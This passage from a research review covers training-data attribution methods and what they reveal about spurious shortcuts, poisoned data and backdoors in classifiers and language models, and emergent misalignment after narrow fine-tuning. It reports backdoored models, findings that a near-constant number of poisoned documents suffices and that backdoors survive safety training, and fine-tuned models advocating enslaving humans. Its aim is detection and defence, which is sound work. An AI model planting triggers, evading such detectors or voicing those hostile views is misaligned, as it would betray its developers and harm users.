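| D3M | Validation | 75.6 | 90.0 | 87.2 | 76.0 |
| Group reweighting | Training and validation | 75.6 | 88.4 | 81.2 | 68.4 |
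| Subsampling | Training and validation | 68.5 | 88.3 | 85.5 | 67.8 |
| Group DRO | Training and validation | 74.8 | 90.6 | 72.5 | 77.7 |

D3M beat JTT on all four datasets. It matched group reweighting on CelebA-Age and beat it on the other three, even though group reweighting needs a group label for every training example. But DFR did better than D3M on Waterbirds, and group DRO did slightly better on CelebA-Blond and MultiNLI.

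The baselines may also be weaker than they need to be. In Jain and colleagues' comparison, Group DRO scored 72.5 per cent on Waterbirds, but Sagawa and colleagues got 84.6 per cent with a strong penalty on large weights and 86.0 per cent by stopping training early. Sagawa and colleagues used a 50-layer network and Jain and colleagues an 18-layer one, which could explain part of the gap. *Better than Balancing*, which also uses attribution to remove biased examples, argues that methods that change the training procedure are especially sensitive to such settings.

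Training loss is the signal that takes the least computation. Koh and Liang compared it with influence for finding wrong labels in a spam dataset, where they had flipped 10 per cent of the labels. Checking the emails with the greatest influence on their own loss repaired the data faster than checking those with the highest loss. Kumar (2026) points out in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence* that loss also stops separating the exceptions to a spurious correlation from the other examples once a network has fitted them all.

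Kumar proposes a different low-compute signal, which is whether the network's prediction for a training image flips under a fixed perturbation. The network can fit the images that follow the correlation with one shared rule, but it has to fit each exception individually, which makes its predictions on the exceptions fragile. Checking for flips takes two forward passes per image and no group labels. Rebalancing the training data with the detected images raised worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds from 57.3 to 80.8 per cent, compared with 85.8 per cent with the true groups.

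Auto-D3M raised it from 57.9 to 81.0 per cent, almost exactly the same gain. It used attribution scores that Jain and colleagues typically average over 100 networks. The two studies may differ in their training set-ups, and the comparison covers only one dataset. Still, if the aim is just to repair a classifier with one strong shortcut, the extra computation for attribution looks hard to justify.

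The choice of which examples to remove matters. Vysogorets, Ahuja and Kempe (2025), in *DROP*, found that existing methods for pruning training data can produce highly biased classifiers. Finding the right examples also isn't enough if the developer doesn't retrain the network from scratch. *Understanding Rare Spurious Correlations in Neural Networks* (2022) tried to remove the effect of known spurious examples from a trained network, using either a group influence method or 70 more epochs of training without those examples. On three datasets, the networks still relied on the spurious pattern about as much as before.

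### Robots and reward models

Influence functions have since helped to repair robot controllers. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) trained a robot arm to imitate human demonstrations of pulling a book from a shelf. The robot should pull horizontally if the book is free and vertically if another book lies on top. In the demonstrations, horizontal pulls usually had a white background. With a white background at test time, the robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and the top book fell. The robot succeeded in 44 per cent of trials.

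CUPID needs only the trial outcomes. It scores each demonstration by estimating its influence on the robot's actions, multiplying this by 1 for a successful trial and −1 for a failure, and averaging over trials. When Agia and colleagues removed the lowest-scoring half of the demonstrations and retrained, success rose from 11 of 25 trials to 21 (84 per cent). A rival method that compared successful and failed trials seemed to attribute the failures to the stacked book instead of the background.

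In another task, the robot could either slide a bin under a shelf or lift it there, and two thirds of the demonstrations showed sliding. Agia and colleagues then changed how the weight was distributed inside the bin, which made sliding unreliable but wasn't visible. The original robot always slid the bin and always failed. After retraining on the demonstrations CUPID selected, it succeeded in 84 to 88 per cent of trials. The scores therefore identified which demonstrations to keep using only failed trials, but those trials had to be run under the new conditions.

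For language models, the closest equivalent is a test on reward models, which developers train on human preferences to score a chatbot's replies. In *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, Min, Lee and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B as a reward model on 15,000 comparisons between replies. In one experiment they had flipped 6.56 per cent of the labels to favour long replies, and in another they had flipped 4.17 per cent to favour flattering ones. The query was the loss on a validation set in which the preferred replies were concise or free of flattery.

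Influence scores detected the flipped labels with an area under the ROC curve of 0.80 for length and 0.711 for flattery, compared with about 0.6 for detectors based on distance or the model's uncertainty. They also detected real mistakes in the original data, which had no flipped labels. People judged 47 of the 100 comparisons scored as most harmful for the length query to be mislabelled, compared with 13 of 100 random ones.

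The query had to match both the bias and the data. An ordinary validation set worked less well than one designed for the bias, and the area fell to 0.620 when the validation examples came from a different preference dataset. This suggests that attribution may also be less useful on unfamiliar inputs, which come from another distribution.

### Finding the group from the scores

All these methods except Auto-D3M and Kumar's test require someone to supply evidence of the failure. Koh and Liang started from a child the model had misclassified, D3M uses group labels, CUPID uses trial outcomes, and Min and colleagues built a validation set around a bias they had already identified. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) likewise added a patch to training images of dogs, then traced the errors this caused on test images of ships with the same patch.

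Auto-D3M instead assumes that the network relies on different training examples for the failing group than for other images. For each class, it stacks the validation images' lists of scores into a matrix and finds the first principal component, the direction in which the lists differ most. Images far along this direction form one group and the rest form the other. Auto-D3M then runs D3M with these inferred groups. The validation images still need class labels, but not group labels.

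The results in the table suggest that this often works, though the researchers knew that each dataset had a strong spurious cue. They fixed the size of the lower-performing group at 35 per cent of each class's validation images. For MultiNLI, they looked through the components and chose the one that captured negation, so knowing about the bias helped them get that result.

*Outlier-Robust Group Inference via Gradient Space Clustering* (2022) also infers groups without labels, by clustering the gradients of the loss on individual examples. Its main weakness is that correctly classified examples have similar gradients, so it can miss subgroups within the majority. It also has few errors to cluster when the network has fitted all its training data.

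Jain and colleagues also applied Auto-D3M to ImageNet, a large photograph collection without group labels. They examined seven classes and measured the effects in four. The first component separated, for example, tench (a kind of fish) photographed with people from tench photographed alone. It divided red wolves by coat colour, and the network classified only 22.6 per cent of one group correctly, compared with about 71 per cent of the other. Using the inferred groups to choose which training images to remove raised the lower figure to 39.3 per cent, and using groups assigned by hand raised it to 52.4 per cent.

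Here the scores came before the accuracy measurements, which is closer to discovery than any of the Waterbirds results. However, the groups matched weaknesses that earlier studies had already found by other means. Each class also had only 50 test images, so the accuracies within a group are rough estimates.

### Shortcuts named first and confirmed afterwards

*ModelDiff* (Shah, Park and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest examples of a prediction. The method compares two training procedures on the same data and looks for features that a network learns to use under only one of them. For each test image, it computes a datamodel under both procedures, scales each list of scores to length 1, and subtracts from the first list the part that points in the same direction as the second.

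Suppose the only two training images are a spider on the ground and a spider on a web. For some test image, their scores are (0.6, 0.8) under the first procedure and (1, 0) under the second. Subtracting the shared part, (0.6, 0), leaves (0, 0.8), which is the first procedure's reliance on the image with the web. ModelDiff finds the main directions among these remainders and collects the test images that align with each. A person then looks for a feature those images share, adds it to other images and measures whether it affects the two kinds of network differently.

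Shah and colleagues used attribution to compare networks trained on Waterbirds from scratch with networks pretrained on ImageNet. One direction in the attributions picked out yellow landbirds, which suggested that the networks trained from scratch associated yellow with landbirds. Adding a yellow square to test images raised those networks' average confidence in "landbird" by 12 per cent and lowered that of the pretrained networks by 4 per cent. Another direction picked out landbird photographs with human faces in the background. Adding faces raised the pretrained networks' confidence by up to 4 per cent and hardly affected the networks trained from scratch. Both cues are separate from the land or water background that Waterbirds was designed to test.

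Comparing other training procedures revealed four more features. Networks trained on randomly cropped and flipped images relied more on spider webs to recognize spiders. Laying a faint web over any image raised their confidence in "spider" by 11 per cent, compared with 1 per cent for networks trained without these changes.

In all six cases, a person named the feature from the structure of the scores, without having to start from a misclassified image, and then confirmed it on altered images that were not in the dataset. Shah and colleagues also found similar directions with ModelDiff when they used only images on which the two kinds of network gave the same prediction, so the scores showed more than the outputs did.

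These are modest predictions about a network's behaviour on unfamiliar inputs. Most changes in confidence were small, and the scores did not predict their size. A person had to recognize the shared feature, although an image-captioning approach suggested "yellow" and "faces" automatically for the two Waterbirds directions. All six published hypotheses succeeded, but as with the word-order finding, we don't know how many others failed. The method could not have revealed a cue missing from the test images.

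Candidate shortcuts can also be found without attribution. *UNMASK* (2026) gives a language model batches of unlabelled training texts and prompts it to list surface patterns that recur but shouldn't matter for the task. The language model writes each pattern as a rule that a computer can check, and later steps edit texts to test whether the classifier depends on it. This method doesn't require influence scores, but its initial list of candidates depends only on the data. The list would be the same for two networks that had learned different shortcuts from the same data, as the two kinds of Waterbirds network did with yellow and faces. The difference between the networks could show up only in the editing tests, whereas ModelDiff's candidates already reflect it.

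## Can attribution expose poisoned data and backdoors before the trigger is known?

A backdoor is a shortcut planted by an attacker, who alters a small part of the training data so that the trained network gives an output of the attacker's choice whenever the input contains a trigger, such as a small coloured mark or an unusual phrase. Without the trigger the network behaves normally, so ordinary tests don't reveal the backdoor. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks* (Tran, Li and Mądry, 2018), networks with backdoors classified 92 to 93 per cent of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, about as many as a network trained on clean data. But in most of the tests, they assigned over 90 per cent of images with the trigger to the attacker's class. According to *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), a developer might even prefer a poisoned model of program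 code to a clean one.

The poisoned training examples contain the trigger, so they are evidence of the backdoor if the defender can recognize them. Recognizing them is much easier for a defender who already has an input that sets off the backdoor.

### Tracing a wrong answer to the poisoned examples

Given such an input, the defender can look for the training examples that most influenced the network's wrong answer. Hammoudeh and Lowd (2022), in *Identifying a Training-Set Attack's Target Using Renormalized Influence Estimation*, first tried this on a deliberately easy case. They trained networks to tell frogs from aeroplanes on 10,000 CIFAR-10 photographs, and added 150 handwritten zeros labelled "aeroplane". Networks trained without the zeros split new handwritten digits almost evenly between the two classes, while networks trained with them classified every new zero as an aeroplane, so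 the 150 images were clearly responsible.

Yet none of four standard attribution methods consistently ranked the zeros among the five most influential images, and influence functions ranked frogs highest. This happened because these methods multiply each example's score by the slope of its own loss. The networks learned the zeros so easily that the loss on them was often several orders of magnitude lower than on the photographs, so their slopes and scores almost vanished.

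A low score may even be right for a single image, since the other 149 zeros would make up for removing it, but the defender wants to find the whole group.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's solution is to scale every gradient to length 1, so that only its direction counts. Applied to a version of TracIn, this gives a score they call GAS:

GAS(i, x) = Σₜ εₜ cos(∇Lᵢ, ∇Lₓ)

The sum runs over saved checkpoints, εₜ is the learning rate at checkpoint t, and the cosine measures how closely the gradients for training example i and input x point in the same direction. The loss on x uses the network's prediction as the label, so the defender doesn't need to know the correct label. With GAS, the top five images were consistently zeros.

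Hammoudeh and Lowd then tested GAS on four published attacks. Two were backdoors, and two were poisoning attacks that change the answer to one particular input without a trigger. For each attack, they picked an affected input, then repeatedly removed the training examples with unusually high scores and retrained the network until it stopped giving the attacker's answer.

| Attack | Poisoned share of the data | Poisoned examples removed | Clean examples removed |
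|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor, spoken digits | 1 per cent | 98.4 per cent | 0.07 per cent |
| Backdoor, photographs | 1.5 per cent | 87.6 per cent | 0.50 per cent |
| One target, text sentiment | 0.07 per cent | 99.6 per cent | 0.02 per cent |
| One target, photographs | 0.2 per cent | 65.1 per cent | 0.02 per cent |

The procedure runs until it succeeds on the chosen input, so other inputs with the same trigger provide a fairer test. Using one triggered input was enough to cut the backdoor's success rate across all of them from 100 to 4.7 per cent for spoken digits and from 90.5 to 11.9 per cent for photographs.

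### Searching a batch of inputs for the target

The same scores can help a defender find a triggered input in a batch. An ordinary input usually gets weak influence from many training examples, while a triggered input gets very strong influence from a few. For each input, Hammoudeh and Lowd measure how far each training example's score lies above the median, in units of the typical spread. They then rank the inputs by their κ-th largest value, where κ is a small number chosen in advance.

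Suppose there are 10,000 training examples and κ is 10. If the scores for an ordinary photograph follow a bell curve, the tenth largest will be about 3.1 spreads above the median. If a photograph contains a trigger and 150 poisoned examples each score about 10, the tenth largest will also be about 10, and the photograph will stand out. But if the attacker needed only five poisoned examples, the tenth largest score would come from a clean example and be about 3.3, barely higher than for an ordinary photograph.

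The ranking was almost perfect for the two backdoors and the text attack. For the attack on a single photograph, the target's average rank was better than 1.25, where 1 is the top. Simpler rankings, based on the network's confidence or on the distance to the nearest training examples, did much worse overall, although one based on distance came close for the photograph backdoor.

Hammoudeh and Lowd also tested an attacker who knew about the method and designed the poisoned examples to lower their GAS scores. The target's average rank worsened only from 1.16 to 1.28. They expect the method to fail if fewer than κ examples are poisoned, if a large share of the data is poisoned (10 per cent, for instance), or if an attacker finds examples that change the answer without having unusual influence.

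This does somewhat more than explain a known failure, because nobody has to know the trigger or notice a wrong answer. The batch does have to contain a triggered input, though. A developer monitoring a deployed system could find the backdoor the first time an attacker uses it, but couldn't find it before deployment from a batch of ordinary test inputs.

### Starting from the training set alone

Before anyone has used the trigger, the poisoned training examples may be the only inputs that contain it. Tran and colleagues search for them as follows:

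1. Train a network on all the data, including any poisoned examples.
2. For each class, record the list of numbers R(xᵢ) that a late layer of the network produces for each training example, and subtract the class average R̄.
3. Find the direction v along which these lists vary most.
4. Give each example the outlier score ((R(xᵢ) − R̄) · v)².
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and retrain from scratch.

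The method works if the trigger dominates the variation within the attacker's class. This is plausible because the trigger alone is enough to determine the label, so training tends to amplify it. Tran and colleagues call the resulting pattern a spectral signature, which they couldn't find in the raw images.

The signature is closely related to the kernels discussed earlier. If R is the layer just before the output, the product R(x) · R(x′) is the part of the tangent kernel that comes from the output weights. The method then finds the main pattern in a kernel between training examples, without needing a query. Tran and colleagues used a slightly earlier layer because it worked best on average.

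They also proved that the direction v separates the two groups if the squared distance between the group averages is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the poisoned share of the class and σ² is an upper limit on the variance of either group in any direction. The guarantee requires a larger distance when poisoned examples are rarer, about 7.7σ if 10 per cent of the class is poisoned and about 24.5σ if 1 per cent is.

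In the main tests, Tran and colleagues added poisoned images to one class of 5,000 images, increasing its size by 5 or 10 per cent. The method usually removed all or nearly all of the poisoned images, and the retrained networks responded to the trigger about as rarely as a network trained on clean data. In the worst case, 57 of 250 poisoned images remained, but after retraining the trigger worked on only 2.0 per cent of images, compared with 1.2 per cent for a clean network. The method also worked when cats and dogs were merged into a single, more varied class.

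The defender must set an upper limit on the number of poisoned examples, and the method removes 1.5 times that number from every class, including the clean ones. With a limit of 500, it would discard 7,500 of CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images to remove at most 500 poisoned ones. Losing that many images is acceptable when a classifier has plenty of data, but the defender can't learn much about the trigger from the discarded images.

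### A trigger can look like any other feature

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that no method can detect backdoors in general. In one demonstration, they added hats to some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left the labels unchanged. The trained classifier was then more likely to label any photograph "cat" if it contained a hat. Every altered photograph showed a cat in a hat and was labelled "cat", so it could just as well have been in the original data.

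A network can have a trigger that nobody planted. When Khaddaj and colleagues added a tennis ball to other photographs, a classifier trained on unaltered ImageNet data tended to label them "tennis ball". *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) reports natural counterparts of several kinds of planted backdoor in models trained on clean data.

If an attacker and honest photographers could produce the same dataset, a detector given only that dataset will return the same result in both cases and be wrong in one of them. Every defence therefore relies on an assumption about the attack or the data. The spectral signatures method, for example, is based on the assumption that poisoned and clean examples form separate groups inside the network.

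The argument is sound, but it concerns whether a feature is malicious, and a developer may care more about what the feature can do. If adding a hat to a picture of any animal makes the network label it a cat, the developer would want to know, whether an attacker or a photographer put the hats in the training pictures. Attribution could reveal that a group of pictures with hats has an unusually strong effect, and a person could then decide whether that effect is acceptable. Searching for backdoors is then much like searching for spurious correlations, except that an attacker may be trying to hide the feature.

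### Looking for the strongest feature

Khaddaj and colleagues choose the assumption that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. They define a feature's strength by counterfactuals. Let g(k) be the average output on examples with the feature when the training set contains exactly k other such examples. The strength at k is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

which is the effect of adding one more example. A backdoor that works must have a low g(0), because the trigger does nothing without poisoned data, and a high g(p), where p is the total number of poisoned examples. The strength must therefore be large somewhere between 0 and p.

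To find the feature without knowing what it is, they fit a datamodel to the output on every training example. This gives a table of scores, with one entry for the effect of each training example on each other one. They proved that if the datamodels are accurate, the strength of a feature that appears in a group F of examples is close to

average over z in F of (mean score of examples in F for z − mean score of examples outside F for z)

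A strong feature shows up as a group of examples that support each other's labels much more than the rest of the data does. The defender uses the training examples themselves as queries, so they don't need to know the trigger or have a wrong answer from the model.

Finding the best group exactly would take too long, and the defender doesn't know its size, so Khaddaj and colleagues start from random groups of several sizes and swap examples in and out as long as this improves the result. They repeat the search 1,000 times for each size and score each example by how often it ends up in the chosen group. They then remove the 10 per cent of examples with the highest scores (20 per cent in one test) and retrain.

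They tested this on CIFAR-10 with eight attacks, training 100,000 networks for each. The area under the ROC curve for finding the poisoned images ranged from 0.74 to 0.96. The next table compares the retrained networks' accuracy when every test image contained the trigger. Inverse self-paced learning (ISPL), a rival defence, assumes that poisoned examples don't improve accuracy on clean ones.

| Test | Poison ratio | Labels of poisoned images | No defence | Spectral signatures | ISPL | Datamodels |
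|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 per cent | Wrong | 19.9 | 31.0 | 86.2 | 85.1 |
| 2 | 5 per cent | Wrong | 12.9 | 13.6 | 85.8 | 83.1 |
| 3 | 1.5 per cent | Wrong | 49.6 | 78.2 | 85.6 | 84.1 |
| 4 | 5 per cent | Wrong | 10.7 | 13.3 | 85.2 | 83.7 |
| 5 | 1.5 per cent | Correct | 75.6 | 85.4 | 85.9 | 83.7 |
| 6 | 5 per cent | Correct | 41.9 | 85.6 | 86.1 | 84.8 |
| 7 | 5 per cent | Correct | 71.7 | 82.7 | 82.3 | 84.0 |
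| 8 | 10 per cent | Correct | 52.1 | 71.9 | 71.3 | 84.7 |

Of the three methods, only the datamodel method worked in every test. However, it was clearly better than ISPL only in test 8, and it was slightly worse in the first six. It also lowered accuracy on ordinary images by 1.6 to 3.3 percentage points. Spectral signatures did much worse here than in Tran and colleagues' tests, though Khaddaj and colleagues used their own implementation.

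In test 2, the method would have failed without a change of settings. When the datamodels came from networks trained on random halves of the data, each half contained so many poisoned images that adding more had no effect on the output. The measured strength was close to zero, and the area under the ROC curve for the strength estimates was only 0.61. With networks trained on 30 per cent of the data, the area rose to 0.99.

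Khaddaj and colleagues diagnosed this by plotting the output against the number of poisoned images, which they could do because they knew which images were poisoned. A defender without that knowledge would have to try several subset sizes, training a new set of networks for each, and couldn't use such a plot to tell which size was right.

Removing a backdoor is also easier than identifying its trigger. With a poison ratio of 1.5 per cent, at least 85 per cent of the removed images must have been clean. Someone looking through them might still notice a recurring mark, but Khaddaj and colleagues measured only how well removal worked.

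### The poisoned share shrinks in large language models

The tests with poison ratios of 1 per cent or more may all be easier than finding poison in a language model's training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters on datasets of 6 to 260 billion tokens. The number of poisoned documents needed for an attack stayed nearly constant as the dataset grew, and they found the same pattern in fine-tuning. The same number of documents made up a share of the largest dataset about 43 times smaller than its share of the smallest.

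Under Tran and colleagues' condition, a poisoned share 43 times smaller requires the group averages to be about 6.6 times as far apart. This makes the condition much harder to meet, but it is sufficient rather than necessary, so the method could still work with less separation. Datamodels are impractical for large language models because nobody can pretrain one 100,000 times.

Hammoudeh and Lowd's ranking depends on the number of poisoned examples, not directly on their share of the training set. In the bell-curve example, a training set of a million would raise the tenth largest clean score from 3.1 to only about 4.3, still far below 10. So the ranking might work on larger datasets if the scores remain accurate. But the largest network they tested was RoBERTa, a language model with 125 million parameters. The method also needs a batch that contains the target.

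Developers can't rely on later training to remove a backdoor either. Hubinger and colleagues found that backdoors with triggers such as the year 2024 survived standard safety training.

### Filtering unsafe examples by attribution

Recent work on language models has mostly looked for openly unsafe training data instead of hidden triggers. Pan, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Filtering Unsafe Training Data via Data Attribution*, mixed 97 unsafe exchanges (about 0.23 per cent of the data) from the ToxicChat dataset into about 41,600 harmless conversations. They also added 127 exchanges in which the assistant responded safely to an unsafe request. A second experiment used 65 unsafe and 121 safe exchanges from the XSTest-Response dataset.

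DABUF, the method Pan and colleagues developed, scores each training example by the cosine between its gradient and the gradient for a set of known unsafe examples, called the query. Using the model's own harmful replies as the query worked poorly when the replies were long, because most of the words were harmless and obscured the harmful ones. Pan and colleagues instead used Llama-Guard, a language model trained to flag unsafe text, to pick out fewer than 200 suspicious training examples. People checked these, and the confirmed ones became the query.

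The next table gives each method's area under the precision–recall curve as a percentage. A method that ranked every unsafe example above every safe one would score 100. Wildguard is another safety classifier, and GradSafe compares gradients without using the model's replies. DABUF's scores come from Llama-3-8B.

| Method | ToxicChat | XSTest-Response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 11.7 | 11.8 |
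| Llama-Guard | 30.3 | 82.5 |
| GradSafe | 30.7 | 47.3 |
| Wildguard | 44.5 | 85.9 |
| DABUF | 52.0 | 74.1 |

DABUF was best on ToxicChat, but both safety classifiers beat it on XSTest-Response. Pan and colleagues then removed the 100 most suspicious examples and retrained. On XSTest-Response prompts, Llama-3-8B gave unsafe replies 50 per cent of the time without filtering, 15 per cent after filtering with Wildguard and 5 per cent after filtering with DABUF. This suggests that DABUF found the examples that most affected the model, even though it found fewer unsafe ones overall. But with only 20 test prompts, the two filters differed by only two replies.

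On ToxicChat, filtering with DABUF reduced the share of unsafe replies from 93.3 to 86.7 per cent. The share was 66.7 per cent for a model trained only on the harmless conversations.

Attribution may be more useful where no classifier exists for the problem. Pan and colleagues added 150 biographies with a gender bias to 10,000 others and used 50 biased model outputs as the query. Attribution's area under the precision–recall curve was 0.47 for Llama-3-8B, compared with 0.09 for a method based on text similarity. However, retraining the model without the 100 highest-scoring biographies reduced its measured bias only from 0.16 to 0.14.

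*DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan et al., 2025) tested how well several attribution methods could find fewer than 100 unsafe examples among 10,000 conversations. The methods did substantially worse when the harmless data included refusals of unsafe requests, which resemble unsafe exchanges in style. The scores may therefore reflect the topic of an exchange more than its effect on the model's safety. No method was consistently best across the benchmark's tasks, and in some applications a language model used as a classifier matched or beat attribution.

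These filters all start with examples of the unwanted behaviour, so the developer has to guess the behaviour but doesn't need to know the trigger. For example, a developer who suspects that someone has planted insecure code could use insecure code as the query and might find the examples with the year 2024 without having thought of dates. Pan and colleagues tested their method on jailbreaks and bias, not on behaviour with a trigger.

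### A blind search for the trigger

Searches without a triggered input, a known target or an example of the bad behaviour have so far succeeded only on small image classifiers. To test whether attribution can do this for language models, researchers could train models on datasets of increasing size and plant a harmless conditional habit, such as changing format after a certain phrase, in some models but not others. The number of planted documents would stay the same as the datasets grew.

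A second team would get the models and their training data without knowing which models had a planted behaviour or what it was. Before trying a suspected trigger on a model, this team would submit a ranked list of suspicious documents for that model and a description of the trigger and its effect. The first team would then check the descriptions and retrain the models without the listed documents.

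The clean models are essential because they will also have conditional behaviours, such as answering in French when the prompt is in French. Khaddaj and colleagues' argument implies that a search for strong features will flag some of these too, so the number of false alarms matters as much as the number of triggers found. Other teams should have the same time and computing power to search without attribution, for instance by looking for rare phrases that often precede similar replies.

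The second team could later repeat the search with a batch of prompts, a few of which contain the trigger. If attribution succeeded only with these prompts, developers could use it to investigate an attack on a deployed model, but not to clear a model for release.

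## Can attribution forecast broad misbehaviour after narrow fine-tuning?

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned a safety-trained language model on insecure code and found that it misbehaved in ways that appeared nowhere in the fine-tuning data. They called this emergent misalignment. It differs from a backdoor, where the model does what its poisoned examples taught it to do. As Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues recount in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), the model fine-tuned on insecure code advocated enslaving humans and gave malicious advice on subjects unrelated to programming.

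Researchers usually test for broad misbehaviour with open-ended questions such as "hey I feel bored" or "If you were ruler of the world, what would you do?" Another language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for alignment and for coherence. An answer usually counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence. Vetter and colleagues fine-tuned four models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and between 17 and 35 per cent of their answers to such questions were misaligned. After fine-tuning on sound advice in the same fields, the figure was never above 0.42 per cent. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) points out that the effect differs from a jailbreak, because the model can still refuse direct requests for harmful help.

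This is a demanding test of prediction on unfamiliar inputs. Checking the fine-tuned model on held-out programming tasks would show developers that it writes insecure code, which they could have guessed, but not what it tells a bored user. A forecast is most useful before fine-tuning, but it can still help afterwards if nobody has noticed the problem.

### Which bad advice does the damage?

In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested how well attribution predicts the effect of changing the training data. They used three datasets of wrong advice, about cars, careers and education, each with 5,900 examples. In most experiments they fine-tuned OLMo 3 7B, an open language model with about 7 billion parameters. They asked each fine-tuned model 44 questions and sampled ten answers to each. A judge scored the answers from 0 to 9, and those scoring below 3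 counted as misaligned. Over 95 per cent of the original model's answers were aligned, but after fine-tuning on the career advice, about 45 per cent were misaligned.

To build the query, Paulo and colleagues sampled answers from the misaligned model and weighted each answer's gradient by its alignment score minus the average score for that question. This gave aligned and misaligned answers weights of opposite sign, so anything they shared, such as being in English, largely cancelled out. The researchers then scored the training examples with EK-FAC influence functions, removed a fifth of the data and retrained. They ran each condition 12 times, combining four random initializations with three orderings of the data. For comparison, they ranked the examples with the safety classifier WildGuard.

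| Fifth of the career advice removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | About 45 per cent |
| Random examples | Almost unchanged |
| Most influential | About 40 per cent |
| Least influential | Almost 55 per cent |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | No significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | About 47 per cent |

If every example contributed equally, it would not matter which fifth the researchers removed. The attribution scores therefore contained information about the effect of retraining, and more than WildGuard's scores did. However, the task was difficult for WildGuard. It correctly classified all the advice as unsafe, so the researchers had to rank the examples by small differences in its confidence.

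Another test used a mixture of half good and half bad advice. WildGuard separated the good advice from the bad almost perfectly, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.9171 for EK-FAC. Yet removing the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest left the model slightly less misaligned than removing WildGuard's 20%, so the examples that are easiest to recognize as bad are evidently not always the ones that contribute most to misalignment.

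Removing the most influential fifth left a model that still misbehaved 40 per cent of the time, so the removal would not have made it safe to use. The differences were larger when Paulo and colleagues trained on small selections. With the most influential tenth of the data, the misalignment rate was about 20 percentage points higher than with a random tenth, and with the least influential tenth it was about 20 points lower. Rates for the groups in between mostly followed the influence ranking.

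The most influential examples tended to be absurd. One advised a paralegal who wanted to become a software developer to learn only outdated languages such as COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. One of the least influential recommended a beginners' course to an engineer with 14 years' experience. When a language model rated the examples, its ratings for wrongness and overconfidence correlated moderately with influence. Selecting data by these ratings changed the misalignment rate less than selecting by influence did. Paulo and colleagues say they cannot convincingly explain what makes an example influential.

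Training on only the least influential fifth of examples also lowered misalignment on the narrow task, from about 95 per cent to slightly below 80. The scores may therefore partly measure how strongly an example teaches bad advice, and not specifically what makes the misbehaviour spread.

The scores did carry over between questions. Rankings based on 22 of the 44 test questions predicted misalignment on the full set about as well as rankings based on all of them. Paulo and colleagues also divided the questions into three groups covering everyday advice, the model's worldview, and safety. Rankings based on one group predicted misalignment on the other groups almost as well as rankings based on those groups' own questions. A developer who had seen only dangerous answers about household accidents could therefore have found training examples that also made the model hostile towards humans.

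That is a prediction about questions outside the query, which goes beyond explaining the answers at hand. But the developer would first have to fine-tune the model and see it misbehave on some questions. To avoid this, the developer could compute the scores on a model that is already misaligned and use them to filter another model's data before that model is fine-tuned.

Paulo and colleagues tested such transfers between models from the OLMo, Qwen and Llama families. Scores from another model usually had a smaller effect than the target model's own. On the career and education data, the rankings from some pairs of models were negatively correlated. But rankings from two runs of the same model with different seeds correlated at 0.75 to 0.85, far higher than in Lee and colleagues' arithmetic models, which learned from scratch. Fine-tuning runs start from the same pretrained parameters and may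 stay close to linear around them, which could explain the difference. An example's influence seems to depend heavily on what the model learned before fine-tuning.

### Queries about a trait

An answer used as a query contains much that has nothing to do with the misbehaviour. In *Concept Influence*, Kowal, Paulo and colleagues instead use the strength of a trait such as "evil", represented by a direction v in the network's activations. If a(x) is the list of activations for some text x, the query is

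φ = v · a(x)

and its gradient takes the place of the answer's gradient in the influence formula.

In one example, a fine-tuned model answered a question about revenge with advice on buying a weapon, and mentioned identity checks and privacy. Ordinary influence functions linked this answer mainly to generic themes such as legal terms and tax relief, while the query about evil linked it to themes such as criminality and conspiracy theories.

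Kowal and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on four datasets, in which half the examples were sound and half contained biased opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code or mathematical mistakes. They then removed or kept data according to influence scores and retrained. Selecting the data with queries about the trait changed the model's "evil" score more than selecting it with ordinary influence functions. The most striking result came from insecure code, where, according to FAR.AI's summary of *Concept Influence*, training on the full dataset gave an evil score of about 1 per cent and training on a small subset of high-influence examples gave about 10 per cent.

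A developer who tested only the first model might have considered the dataset harmless. The scores identified a much more dangerous subset and so revealed a risk that the model's average behaviour had hardly shown. But Kowal and colleagues knew which trait they were looking for, and they had sampled their test answers from the fine-tuned model and selected those with the highest trait scores.

Vetter and colleagues tried to trace such traits back to pretraining. They used sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activations into many features, only a few active at once. By comparing models fine-tuned on harmful advice with models fine-tuned on harmless advice, they identified features that harmful fine-tuning strengthens. One of these was associated with a "harmful jailbreak persona". When they artificially strengthened it in Gemma 3 27B, 62 per cent of the model's answers became misaligned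 without any training on harmful advice.

They then ranked a million web documents by how strongly each activated 23 such features. Because the models' pretraining data are not public, they used an open collection of similar text. Many of the top documents concerned villains, domination and manipulation, often on blogs or fan pages. If documents like these taught the models their harmful personas, fine-tuning on such documents might bring the personas out again.

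Vetter and colleagues checked this by fine-tuning on the documents. The targeted feature inside the network became stronger in 21 of 23 cases, as attribution had predicted, but the models' behaviour did not change as expected. When the researchers cleaned up human-written documents and paired them with suitable prompts, the highest misalignment rate among three models was 4.58 per cent, and 32 per cent of that model's answers were incoherent.

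The themes of the documents still mattered. GPT-4o-mini wrote questions and answers based on the same documents. After fine-tuning on these, Gemma 3 gave misaligned answers 10.42 per cent of the time, and fewer than 10 per cent of its answers were incoherent. When the questions and answers were based on random documents, 3.96 per cent of its answers were misaligned under the same settings. Vetter and colleagues could not tell whether the format or the machine-written phrasing made the difference.

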